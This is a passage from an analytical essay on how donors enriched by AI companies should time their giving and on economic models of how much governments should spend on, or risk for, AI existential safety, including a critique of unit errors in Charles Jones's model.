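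In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell also models patient and impatient donors who support the same cause. In the simplest cases, the impatient donors do all the early spending and the patient donors do all the later spending. This gives the impatient donors an advantage, because they can spend everything on the present knowing that the patient donors will fund the cause later.

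Transformative AI could raise or lower the best spending rate. If money will be useless afterwards, the hazard of AI's arrival is added to δ. Ord estimates this hazard at about 4.4% a year, which would raise the spending rate of the donor with θ = 1 from 1% to 5.4%. If money will still be useful, AI mainly changes what investments earn and what money can buy.

### The argument for waiting until the intelligence explosion

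MacAskill and Davidson think money will still be useful. In a conversation about unfinished research, which Forethought released on 30 July 2026, they shorten Trammell's wait from centuries to years. They argue that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market does not seem to have priced in its effects. They think the donor should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion.

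High returns alone don't establish this. The two-date illustration in the previous section gave the best share to spend before AI arrives as s = 1/(1 + q²G), where G is the growth of the invested money and q is the chance that later money still helps. That formula assumed θ = 0.5. For any θ, the share is

s = 1/(1 + (qG^(1−θ))^(1/θ))

With q = 0.5, it gives these results:

| How fast returns to spending diminish | Share to spend now if G = 10 | Share to spend now if G = 100 |
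|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 29% | 4% |
| θ = 0.7 | 50% | 27% |
| θ = 1 | 67% | 67% |
| θ = 2 | 82% | 93% |

In the top two rows, a higher return is a reason to save more. It makes no difference at θ = 1, and at θ = 2 it is a reason to spend more now, because even a small amount saved will grow into as much as anyone could use later. So the argument holds only if large sums do nearly as much good per dollar as small ones.

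The second part of the case is that AI could make it easier for organisations to grow. Growth is hard today because organisations have to hire, train and manage people. MacAskill and Davidson say that if AI systems can fully replace human workers, this bottleneck disappears, and a donor can pay for ten times as much work without first finding ten times as many good employees. A 2024 column in the Taipei Times had already predicted that individuals or very small groups would be able to run large projects by directing AIs.

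In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of a public discussion held on 9 July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to be finished in their lifetimes and to need only a small staff. They can usually have two of the three. The Gates Foundation, for example, meant to keep its staff small but now employs one or two thousand people. With AI staff, a donor might have all three.

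MacAskill and Davidson also expect donors to find bargains. When AI makes thinking abundant, work that is mainly research, analysis or advice will become cheap compared with land, energy or laboratory time. Large institutions will be slow to notice, so Forethought describes a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for those who adapt faster. Donors could use AI to research biodefence, information security or how AI models work internally. They could also fund work on neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, or spend money to prevent a world in which only a small elite can get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

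Lower costs have the same effect in the formula as a higher return. If a fund grows tenfold while the cost of research falls by 90%, it can buy a hundred times as much research, and at θ = 0.5 the share to spend now falls from 29% to 4%. However, research will be cheaper for everyone, so companies, governments and other donors will take up many of the best projects, and what remains may be worth less. Donors who wait will therefore benefit from the lower costs only where others are slow to act or have no reason to.

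The last part of the case is that donors can still make a difference after AGI arrives, because an intelligence explosion takes time and many of the decisions that money could influence will come up during it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives examples, which Forethought's *Our research* summarises: new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Decisions about these would come in quick succession and be hard to reverse. A donor with a large fund and capable AI staff could respond to each as it came up, whereas a donor today has to guess which ones will matter.

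### The new fortunes

These arguments matter more than they did a few years ago because they might now affect more money. In the Asterisk discussion, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. The foundation holds roughly half. Berger thinks it reasonable to assume that these donors will spend about 10% a year, or $40 billion. That is five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year and about as much as the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025.

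Berger himself points out that both of his inputs are uncertain. The total depends on the share prices of two volatile companies, and nobody has given away new money on this scale before. Reich doubts the 10% figure because in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year in donations.

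Little of the money has been spent so far. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than half a percent of its stake, which Ransohoff valued at $220 billion. Many of the Anthropic donors cannot sell their shares yet, so they must stay invested for now, as MacAskill and Davidson advise. Most of them will face the choice between giving and investing at about the same time.

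Reich expects financial advisers to push donors towards saving. Advisers are already marketing donor-advised funds to Anthropic employees. A donor who puts money in such a fund gets the tax deduction at once but can leave the money invested indefinitely, and the firm that holds it earns fees while it stays there. Berger is less worried because, as he understands it, these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich answers that the industry publishes no figures for individual funds, so the average may combine some donors who empty theirs within a few years with others who never give. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a donor is practising patient philanthropy, which means waiting in order to give more later, or will never get round to giving.

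### If everyone's money grows

Manifund, which runs a grantmaking platform, accepts that investments in AI could earn very high returns. But it objects that people who expect transformative AI already hold AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor with $1 billion can provide half of all philanthropic funding this year or wait until the money has grown tenfold. Over the same period, the shares of donors who will eventually give $100 billion a year also grow tenfold. The first donor's $10 billion then enters a field that spends a trillion dollars a year.

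If a donor's impact depends only on their share of total funding, and everyone's funds grow tenfold, the growth cancels out and G becomes 1. With q = 0.5, the share to spend now is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, compared with 29% if only the donor's money grew tenfold.

In Manifund's more extreme example, the donor's share of funding falls from 50% to 1% because $100 billion a year of locked-up money becomes available. It would fall just as far if nobody's shares rose. With those numbers, the donor should spend almost everything now. But Manifund recommends spending only 30–50% by the end of 2029, so it evidently does not take its simple model literally.

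The model is accurate if each doubling of a field's total spending does the same amount of good, so that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. It is also roughly right for contests such as election campaigns, where each side's spending matters relative to the other's. It is wrong for a donor who pays for things that the newcomers will ignore.

So the objection is stronger for some causes than for others. Berger says $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to total charitable giving in the United States, but that people in fields such as AI safety should expect historically large increases in funding. A donor's share of funding would fall only a little in malaria research, but could fall by 90% or more in AI safety, where spending is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

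How much a donor should spend now also depends on its size. If the OpenAI Foundation holds about half of the new money, the earlier formula for competing donors implies that it should spend 57% now, assuming G = 10, q = 0.5 and all the donors pay for the same things. In practice they will not, which lowers the figure towards 29%.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that new money may crowd out a patient donor's contribution, and they mention that a richer world may have fewer good uses for charity. Reich argues that if AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charitable money, so people who have become rich from AI and believe in that future should give quickly.

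### Whether the moments of influence will have passed

In a passage quoted under Manifund's essay, Mowshowitz disputes the claim that AGI is not a deadline. He argues that by the time a patient donor is ready to give, everyone may be dead, humanity may have already lost, or things may be going well, in which case money will be plentiful and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". In all three cases a saved dollar does little good, so q is close to zero and, under the formula, the donor should spend nearly everything now. He also objects that buying AI shares may speed up the development the donor is worried about. This objection applies more to buying shares than to keeping them, since a foundation that keeps its stake gives the company no new capital.

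His three cases leave out the period before the outcome is settled, which is when MacAskill and Davidson want to spend the money. The disagreement is partly about how long that period lasts and whether outsiders can still influence events during it. Large grants have time to work if the explosion takes several years and governments, companies and the public are still making decisions. But if a few people in one company or government make the important choices within months, a foundation may be unable to influence those choices, however much it spends.

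Carol N, who posted Manifund's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a deeper source of disagreement. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of its potential value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 percentage points to that value, while raising the average achievement from 10% to 11% adds 0.8.

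Someone who accepts those figures will care more about how the new world is organised, and ways to influence that may be easier to see once the intelligence explosion has begun. But the figures don't show which kind of improvement is cheaper, or when. The rules and institutions that determine how well things go could also be settled early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that people cannot always leave these challenges to future AI systems and should begin preparing now.

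Some preparations can't be sped up with more money. Denkenberger, another reader of the essay, cites growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher around the arrival of AGI, so this work needs to be finished before then. MacAskill and Davidson also mention projects with long lead times, and a donor who accepts most of their argument could still fund these first.

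### Whether late money can be spent well

MacAskill's own main worry is that good large-scale philanthropy may require charities to learn by trying something in the real world, waiting to see what happens, and trying again. Extra thinking might not speed this up much, however cheap it is, and he says the whole argument might then fail.

In an essay, Manifund argues that new organisations need time to find out what to do, and that donors need practice too. It doubts that going quickly from small gifts to enormous ones works well, and names MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars since 2019, as the classic case of a donor who did this.

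A change to the two-date illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose that organisations can usefully spend at most ten times as much after AI arrives as they spent before, with q and θ still at 0.5. If investments grow tenfold, this limit raises the best share to spend now from 29% to 50%, because a donor who spends less will end up with money that nobody can use well. If investments grow a hundredfold, the limit raises the best share from 4% to 91%. High returns then become a reason to spend early on building organisations that can use the money. A field that could grow a hundredfold without trouble would need less early spending, with a best share of 29% if investments grow tenfold and 50% if they grow a hundredfold.

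MacAskill partly agrees. In a passage that Manifund quotes, he distinguishes between funding what a donor would have supported anyway, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes. He says the third will often look best. Manifund replies that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving, since grants that build up organisations now also prepare them for larger grants later. If so, the two sides differ less about what kind of grants to make than about how many good ones are available. MacAskill puts the opportunities worth taking now at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund points to elections, on which it expected Americans to spend $20 billion in 2026 and probably much more in 2028.

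The comparison with elections shows that a field can spend billions, but not that the last billion does much good. Manifund would also gain from faster giving, since one of its suggestions is to put $100 million into its own programme, in which chosen individuals decide which projects to fund.

MacAskill suggests that a donor might have an aligned AI run their foundation. Manifund thinks giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over, and would rather expand the use of AI for good while people still have some control over it. MacAskill's suggestion is also partly circular, because a donor can't safely hand over the foundation until someone has made AI trustworthy, and by then one of the best reasons for having the money has gone. AI systems that aren't yet fully trustworthy could do research while people check the results, but the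 checking would limit how fast the donor could spend the money.

Another risk of spending in a hurry is overspending, which MacAskill and Davidson say could attract grifters or distort the field it was meant to help. That risk would apply to a rush by the new donors in 2027 as well as to a later one.

### What the two plans would mean in practice

Giving away 5% of the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion by the end of 2029, the share in MacAskill's draft, would mean giving $11 billion. The 30–50% that Manifund recommends would mean $66 billion to $110 billion. Spread over 2027 to 2029, Manifund's range is three to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Under the basic formula with q = 0.5, giving 5% is best if the donor's money will grow about 76-fold, and giving 30–50% is best if it will grow between four- and ninefold. Two donors who agree about everything else could therefore choose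 shares this far apart because they expect different growth.

American law might rule out the lower figure. Private foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets every year, which comes to about 15% over three years even if the assets don't grow. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is still a public charity, but Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. Donor-advised funds have no payout requirement, so individuals at Anthropic would find it easier to follow MacAskill's plan.

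A donor who waits has to make sure that the money still serves its purpose when it is given. Over a few years, this is much less of a problem than in Trammell's original case. If the chance of value drift is 2% a year, it is 10% over five years and 87% over a century. But the values of someone whose fortune grows tenfold during an upheaval may change faster. Governments that need money would also be tempted to seize the assets of a foundation with $2 trillion, so expropriation becomes more likely the better the investments do.

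Forethought's summary of the conversation suggests guarding against drift by irrevocably handing control of the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. This protects the money's purpose but gives up some of the flexibility that made waiting attractive. A constitution written in 2026 would have to be loose enough to allow for unforeseen events, and that looseness would make it less effective at preventing drift.

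MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Neither the hiring bottleneck nor diminishing returns gives someone with $1 million a reason to wait. By the time that money has grown tenfold, much larger donors will probably have funded the projects the small donor would have chosen. Berger, whose organisation is trying to spend faster, advises anyone who has cash now to spend it faster too, because the new money may soon fill today's most cost-effective funding gaps.

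## The view that governments should spend heavily on preventing catastrophe

Governments already pay to reduce small risks of death, for example by regulating cars and air pollution. To decide how much to pay, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure close to that, which they derive mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

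The case for heavy spending on AI safety applies a value of $10 million per life to the risk of extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified under most assumptions, even for a country that cares only about people alive today.

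### Why future generations need not count

Some philosophers argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments should not base policy on this argument. Many voters reject its premise, and accepting it could justify extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could sustain, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies that would reduce the risk only slightly.

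In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending than now. They estimate that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 expected lives in a population of 330 million. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

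On these values, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a reduction that large would bring benefits worth more than 20 times the costs.

However, AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. Most of the money would go on pandemics, where Shulman and Thornley think the measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks like Covid. The AI spending needs a separate justification. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is several per cent should find that condition easy to meet, but it justifies a budget of $1 billion a year, not hundreds of billions.

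Shulman and Thornley also argue that counting future generations would add little extra safety. The most cost-effective measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures would reduce the risk by less because they overlap with these. If the risk is 1% and two measures would each halve it, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. Citizens' concern for the far future could still justify some extra spending. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild.

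### Jones's model

Jones asks how large the budget should be. In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and mitigation x for one period, which lasts ten years in the main case. At the end of the period, humanity faces a single extinction risk R(x), which is lower if x is higher. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − R(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming c, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts that value because it comes later. At the best budget, the last dollar does equal good in both uses:

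u′(c) = −R′(x) × βV

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives a formula with three factors:

s/(1 − s) = η × R × v

The share of income that should go to mitigation is s = η × R × v. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. R is the size of the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for η and 1% for the risk, so the country should spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

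For a fuller answer, Jones needs to know how the risk falls as spending rises, and assumes the curve

R(x) = R₀(1 − φ + φe^(−ax))

R₀ is the risk without any mitigation, again 1%, and φ is the part of it that money could remove, which Jones sets at half. The speed at which spending lowers the risk, a, comes from a guess that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that part. The curvature of utility, θ, is 2, and the discount rate is 1% a year. With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results vary when one input changes.

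| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
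| The period lasts 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending that works much better than in the main case lowers the best budget, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money does the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including the risk (0% to 2%) and the share of it that spending could remove (0% to 100%). The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

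The best mitigation budget is zero when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. In the model, this happens roughly when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the removable part of the risk were five times smaller, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

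### A mismatch of units

These budgets are too high, because the model mixes years with decades. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Jones values eliminating the whole 1% risk at 1.2 years' GDP, but the spending eliminates only a third of it, so the benefit is worth 0.4 years' GDP, about a quarter of the cost.

The error is in the equation for the best budget. With Jones's inputs for the main case, it becomes

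e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

Both sides of the equation are about 3.0 when s is 15.8%. The right side is 4.23(1 − s)², where 4.23 is the product of 6.93, 0.5, 0.01 and 122. The last of these is the value of remaining life, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older. But 6.93 applies to spending measured in decades of income, while 122 is in years of consumption. Converting 122 to decades gives 12.2, which changes the right side to 0.42(1 − s)². The right side is then always below 1 and the left side never is, so the best budget is zero.

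With the units corrected, every budget in the table falls to zero except the last, which becomes about 2.7% of GDP. So on these inputs, it does matter whether future generations count. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the conclusion of at least 1%, and Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, reports the average of 8%, both without mentioning the units problem.

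Heavy spending can still be justified, but only at a higher risk. If the other inputs stay the same, mitigation becomes worthwhile when the risk over the ten years is above about 2.4%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. A rough recalculation of the simulation suggests that the best budget would be zero in more than three-quarters of the runs, or in about half if the risk could be anywhere up to 10%, a range that Jones also tries. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these answers were not specifically about the next ten years.

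The same correction applies to the short calculation. Its 1.8% of one year's GDP is the total for ten years, so it supports spending about 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States.

### One budget for many possibilities

Jones's 8.1% is the average of what governments would spend if each knew its own inputs exactly, but a government has to choose one budget before it knows which inputs are right.

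Suppose the risk is 10% and there is an even chance that spending to reduce it does nothing. With the units corrected, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP if the spending works and zero if it doesn't, which averages 7.9%. If the government doesn't know whether the spending works, the best budget is 8.3%. This is also the best budget for a 5% risk when the spending is known to work, because spending with an even chance of working removes half as much risk on average.

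The two methods can differ by much more. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the average of the best budgets is 11.6%, but the best single budget is 15.8%, the same as for a definite risk of 10%. Averaging can also give too high a figure. If there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10% and otherwise there is none, the average is 3.2%, but the best single budget is zero because the expected risk of 2% is too low to justify any spending.

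In Jones's model, the best budget depends on the expected size of the removable risk, and a small chance of a very large risk can account for most of that expected size. So although a third of the runs give a best budget of zero, this does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that a government should do nothing.

### How much risk would be acceptable

Jones takes it for granted that people will build transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 version of their paper, also ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. They compare a world that keeps growing at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth rises to 30%, but everyone may die at the start. If W₀ is total welfare in the first world and W_A is total welfare in the second when nothing goes wrong, the highest acceptable risk p satisfies

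(1 − p) × W_A = W₀

The acceptable risk depends mostly on θ, the curvature of utility. At a discount rate of 3%, it is 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, so they conclude that nobody should build such an AI unless the risk is below 0.28%. They would accept a risk of about 1.2% if extinction would come after 50 years, because the AI starts out safe but people cannot correct its goals later.

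The acceptable risk is so low because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At θ = 1.5, that gives them 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Even unlimited wealth could add less than half a per cent, so it cannot justify a risk much bigger than that. If people today consumed only 100 times the zero-value level, they would be at 90% of the ceiling and the acceptable risk would be about 6%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed level of consumption at which life is barely worth living, and there is little evidence for that assumption.

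Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. They use θ = 1, which gives lower figures than their preferred value of θ. People would permanently give up 87.5% of their annual consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows by 30% a year would regain its original level in about seven years, so this sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds.

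But 87.5% is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a recommended budget. Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, do not model how much safety a given sum would buy. They say that people would pay at least 10% of consumption even at the risk estimated by Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, which is below 0.01%. Their calculation, however, assumes that AI has already taken over and that the total chance of extinction is about 2%. For a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction, the same method gives about 0.2% of consumption a year. In the United States, that would be nearly $40 billion a year for complete safety.

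### Covid and asteroids

Jones uses the Covid pandemic to show that such sums are not absurd. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Proportionally, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The comparison supports Jones's minimum of 1%, but not budgets of 8% or 16%.

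In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that Covid deaths were easy to see and the costs of preventing them were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Both comparisons show that a rich country can bear costs of this size, but not that spending as much on AI would work.

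Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that a value of life based on car safety and dangerous jobs applies to extinction, and estimates one from spending on asteroid defence instead. The United States spent at most about $3 billion on a programme that, as a rough guess, halved the risk. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones assumes. However, this estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding such strikes raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

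Chevalier suggests that spending on asteroid defence may be low because the public really cares less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or because people find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. If it is true, low spending on asteroids shows that governments may ignore a good cost-benefit case, not that low spending on AI is right.

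### Whether money can buy safety on this scale

Jones's minimum of 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about as much as Lashkari estimates is invested in all of AI. That would employ 310,000 people at $1 million each, but only about 400 people in the world worked on AI alignment in 2022, by an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. No government could soon spend that much on safety research without wasting most of it.

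However, much of the cost might be lost output rather than spending on research. The cost of Covid was mostly activity that people gave up, and Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. A rule that made AI companies wait for safety tests could reduce GDP by 1% without any spending on research. Jones's model leaves out this kind of mitigation because it treats income as fixed, whatever people do about the risk.

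Spending on safety could also increase the risk of disaster if the money goes to AI companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and can either raise or lower the risk of disaster when it comes. A subsidy for safety work at AI companies might therefore free up the companies' own money for speed. Jones suggests to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could pay for safety research. This would avoid the problem if the research took place outside the AI companies, since the tax would leave them with less money.

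Chevalier adds that a country cannot keep the benefits to itself. If the United States pays for alignment research, others can use the results without contributing, and if it restricts its own AI companies, other countries may speed up to take their place. Because of the first problem, the world as a whole will spend too little unless countries share the cost. The case for US spending still holds, because Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and their package still passes a cost-benefit test. The second problem is more serious, because other countries speeding up could cancel the reduction in risk that the United States has paid for.

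The weakest input is the guess that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. No government has spent that much on one danger, so there is nothing to check the guess against. The guess also determines the estimated effect of small budgets, because on Jones's curve the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the trillionth. The first $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 900,000, far less than the 1 in 65,000 reduction at which Shulman and Thornley's AI programme breaks even.

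Shulman and Thornley expect the opposite pattern, with large gains from the first projects and steeply falling returns afterward. The short calculation is closer to their view. If η is 0.01 at every level of spending, each doubling of the budget lowers the risk by about 0.7% of its current level, whether the doubling costs $100 million or $100 billion. The short calculation therefore still supports spending $56 billion a year at a 1% risk, while the full model with corrected units supports spending nothing. Both use the same value of life, so the difference comes entirely from how much the first dollars reduce the risk.

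A government could try to estimate η by raising its budget in steps. Early grants would show how many good projects there are and whether safety methods work on existing AI systems. But they would not show directly how much the chance of extinction had fallen, so η would remain partly a guess.

### What governments and donors spend now

Shulman and Thornley put world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but they rely on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Growiec and Prettner also use a 2020 figure, about $50 million. Donors' spending has since risen to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not counting what AI companies spend on making their own models safe. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge for 2026 could raise the total considerably, depending on how much goes to safety.

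Chevalier reports that the US government maintained spending on asteroid defence in its 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk. Asteroid defence cost about $300 million in 2025. If donors spend a similar amount on AI safety, their spending is 0.001% of American GDP, a thousandth of Jones's minimum. Jones tells Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

How much more should be spent depends on the argument. Shulman and Thornley's package would provide up to $1 billion a year for AI, the corrected short calculation about $56 billion, and Jones's minimum more than $310 billion. If donors now spend $300 million, the first amount would be about three times that, and there may already be enough projects to use it. The other two would require either a research field many times larger or rules that slow economic growth. The main argument for spending less than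 now uses Jones's own curve, with the units corrected and a risk below 2.4%. It holds only if the first few billion dollars achieve almost nothing.

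## How much danger faster growth is worth

Spending on safety may lower the risk from AI but won't eliminate it, so governments will still have to decide whether and when to let companies build the most powerful systems. Advocates of moving quickly point out that each year of delay means lost income and lives. Advocates of delay reply that extinction is permanent. They disagree about how much risk of extinction a policymaker should accept in exchange for faster growth and longer lives. Published answers range from 1 in 87,000, in one of Growiec and Prettner's calculations, to any risk short of certain extinction.

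### Higher incomes and longer lives

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which came before the paper on mitigation budgets, starts with a choice of how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones made up for illustration. When society switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the incomes they have reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as

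g ≥ h × w

where g is the growth rate, h is the yearly extinction risk, and w is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, w is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Richer people put a higher value on a year of life, so w rises as the economy grows. With these figures, society should stop when w reaches 10.

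How soon that happens depends on θ, the curvature of utility. With log utility (θ = 1), w reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high as today. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. At θ = 2, w reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop when w is 5. Because w is already 6, nobody should switch the AI on, even with log utility.

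In Jones's second model, the only choice is whether to adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. All of the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Curvature (θ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
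|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At θ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and Jones finds that immediate infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, which keeps the acceptable risk low for both Jones and Growiec and Prettner. At θ = 2, Jones's value of life implies that Americans already have six-sevenths of the highest possible utility. Infinite wealth could add only the remaining 14%, and ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, which leaves 7%. Growiec and Prettner get an acceptable risk of 1 in 87,000 at the same θ, mainly because they put people much closer to the ceiling, at 47,000 times the level of consumption at which life has no value, compared with the seven times implied by Jones's figures.

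New products might raise the ceiling on how much people can benefit from consumption. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, cites Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. If AI leads to new products of that importance, Jones's figures for θ above 1 are too cautious.

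Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus a 1% death rate, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 good years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 = 67. A 25% chance of extinction would then break even, even if extra income had no value, because 0.75 × 67 = 50.

In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk at θ = 2, with infinite consumption and half the death rate, rises from 30% to 91%. This is because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies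 a risk of up to 50%. But if people had fewer children as lives lengthened, and the population stayed the same size, the total number of future life-years would not rise, and by that measure longer lives would justify no risk of extinction.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than any figure in the table.

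### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, AI is the only source of growth. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year after society switches the AI off. With nearly log utility and a 1% yearly risk, the best time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. For log utility, society should now stop when

w = (g − 0.02)/h − 0.02/δ

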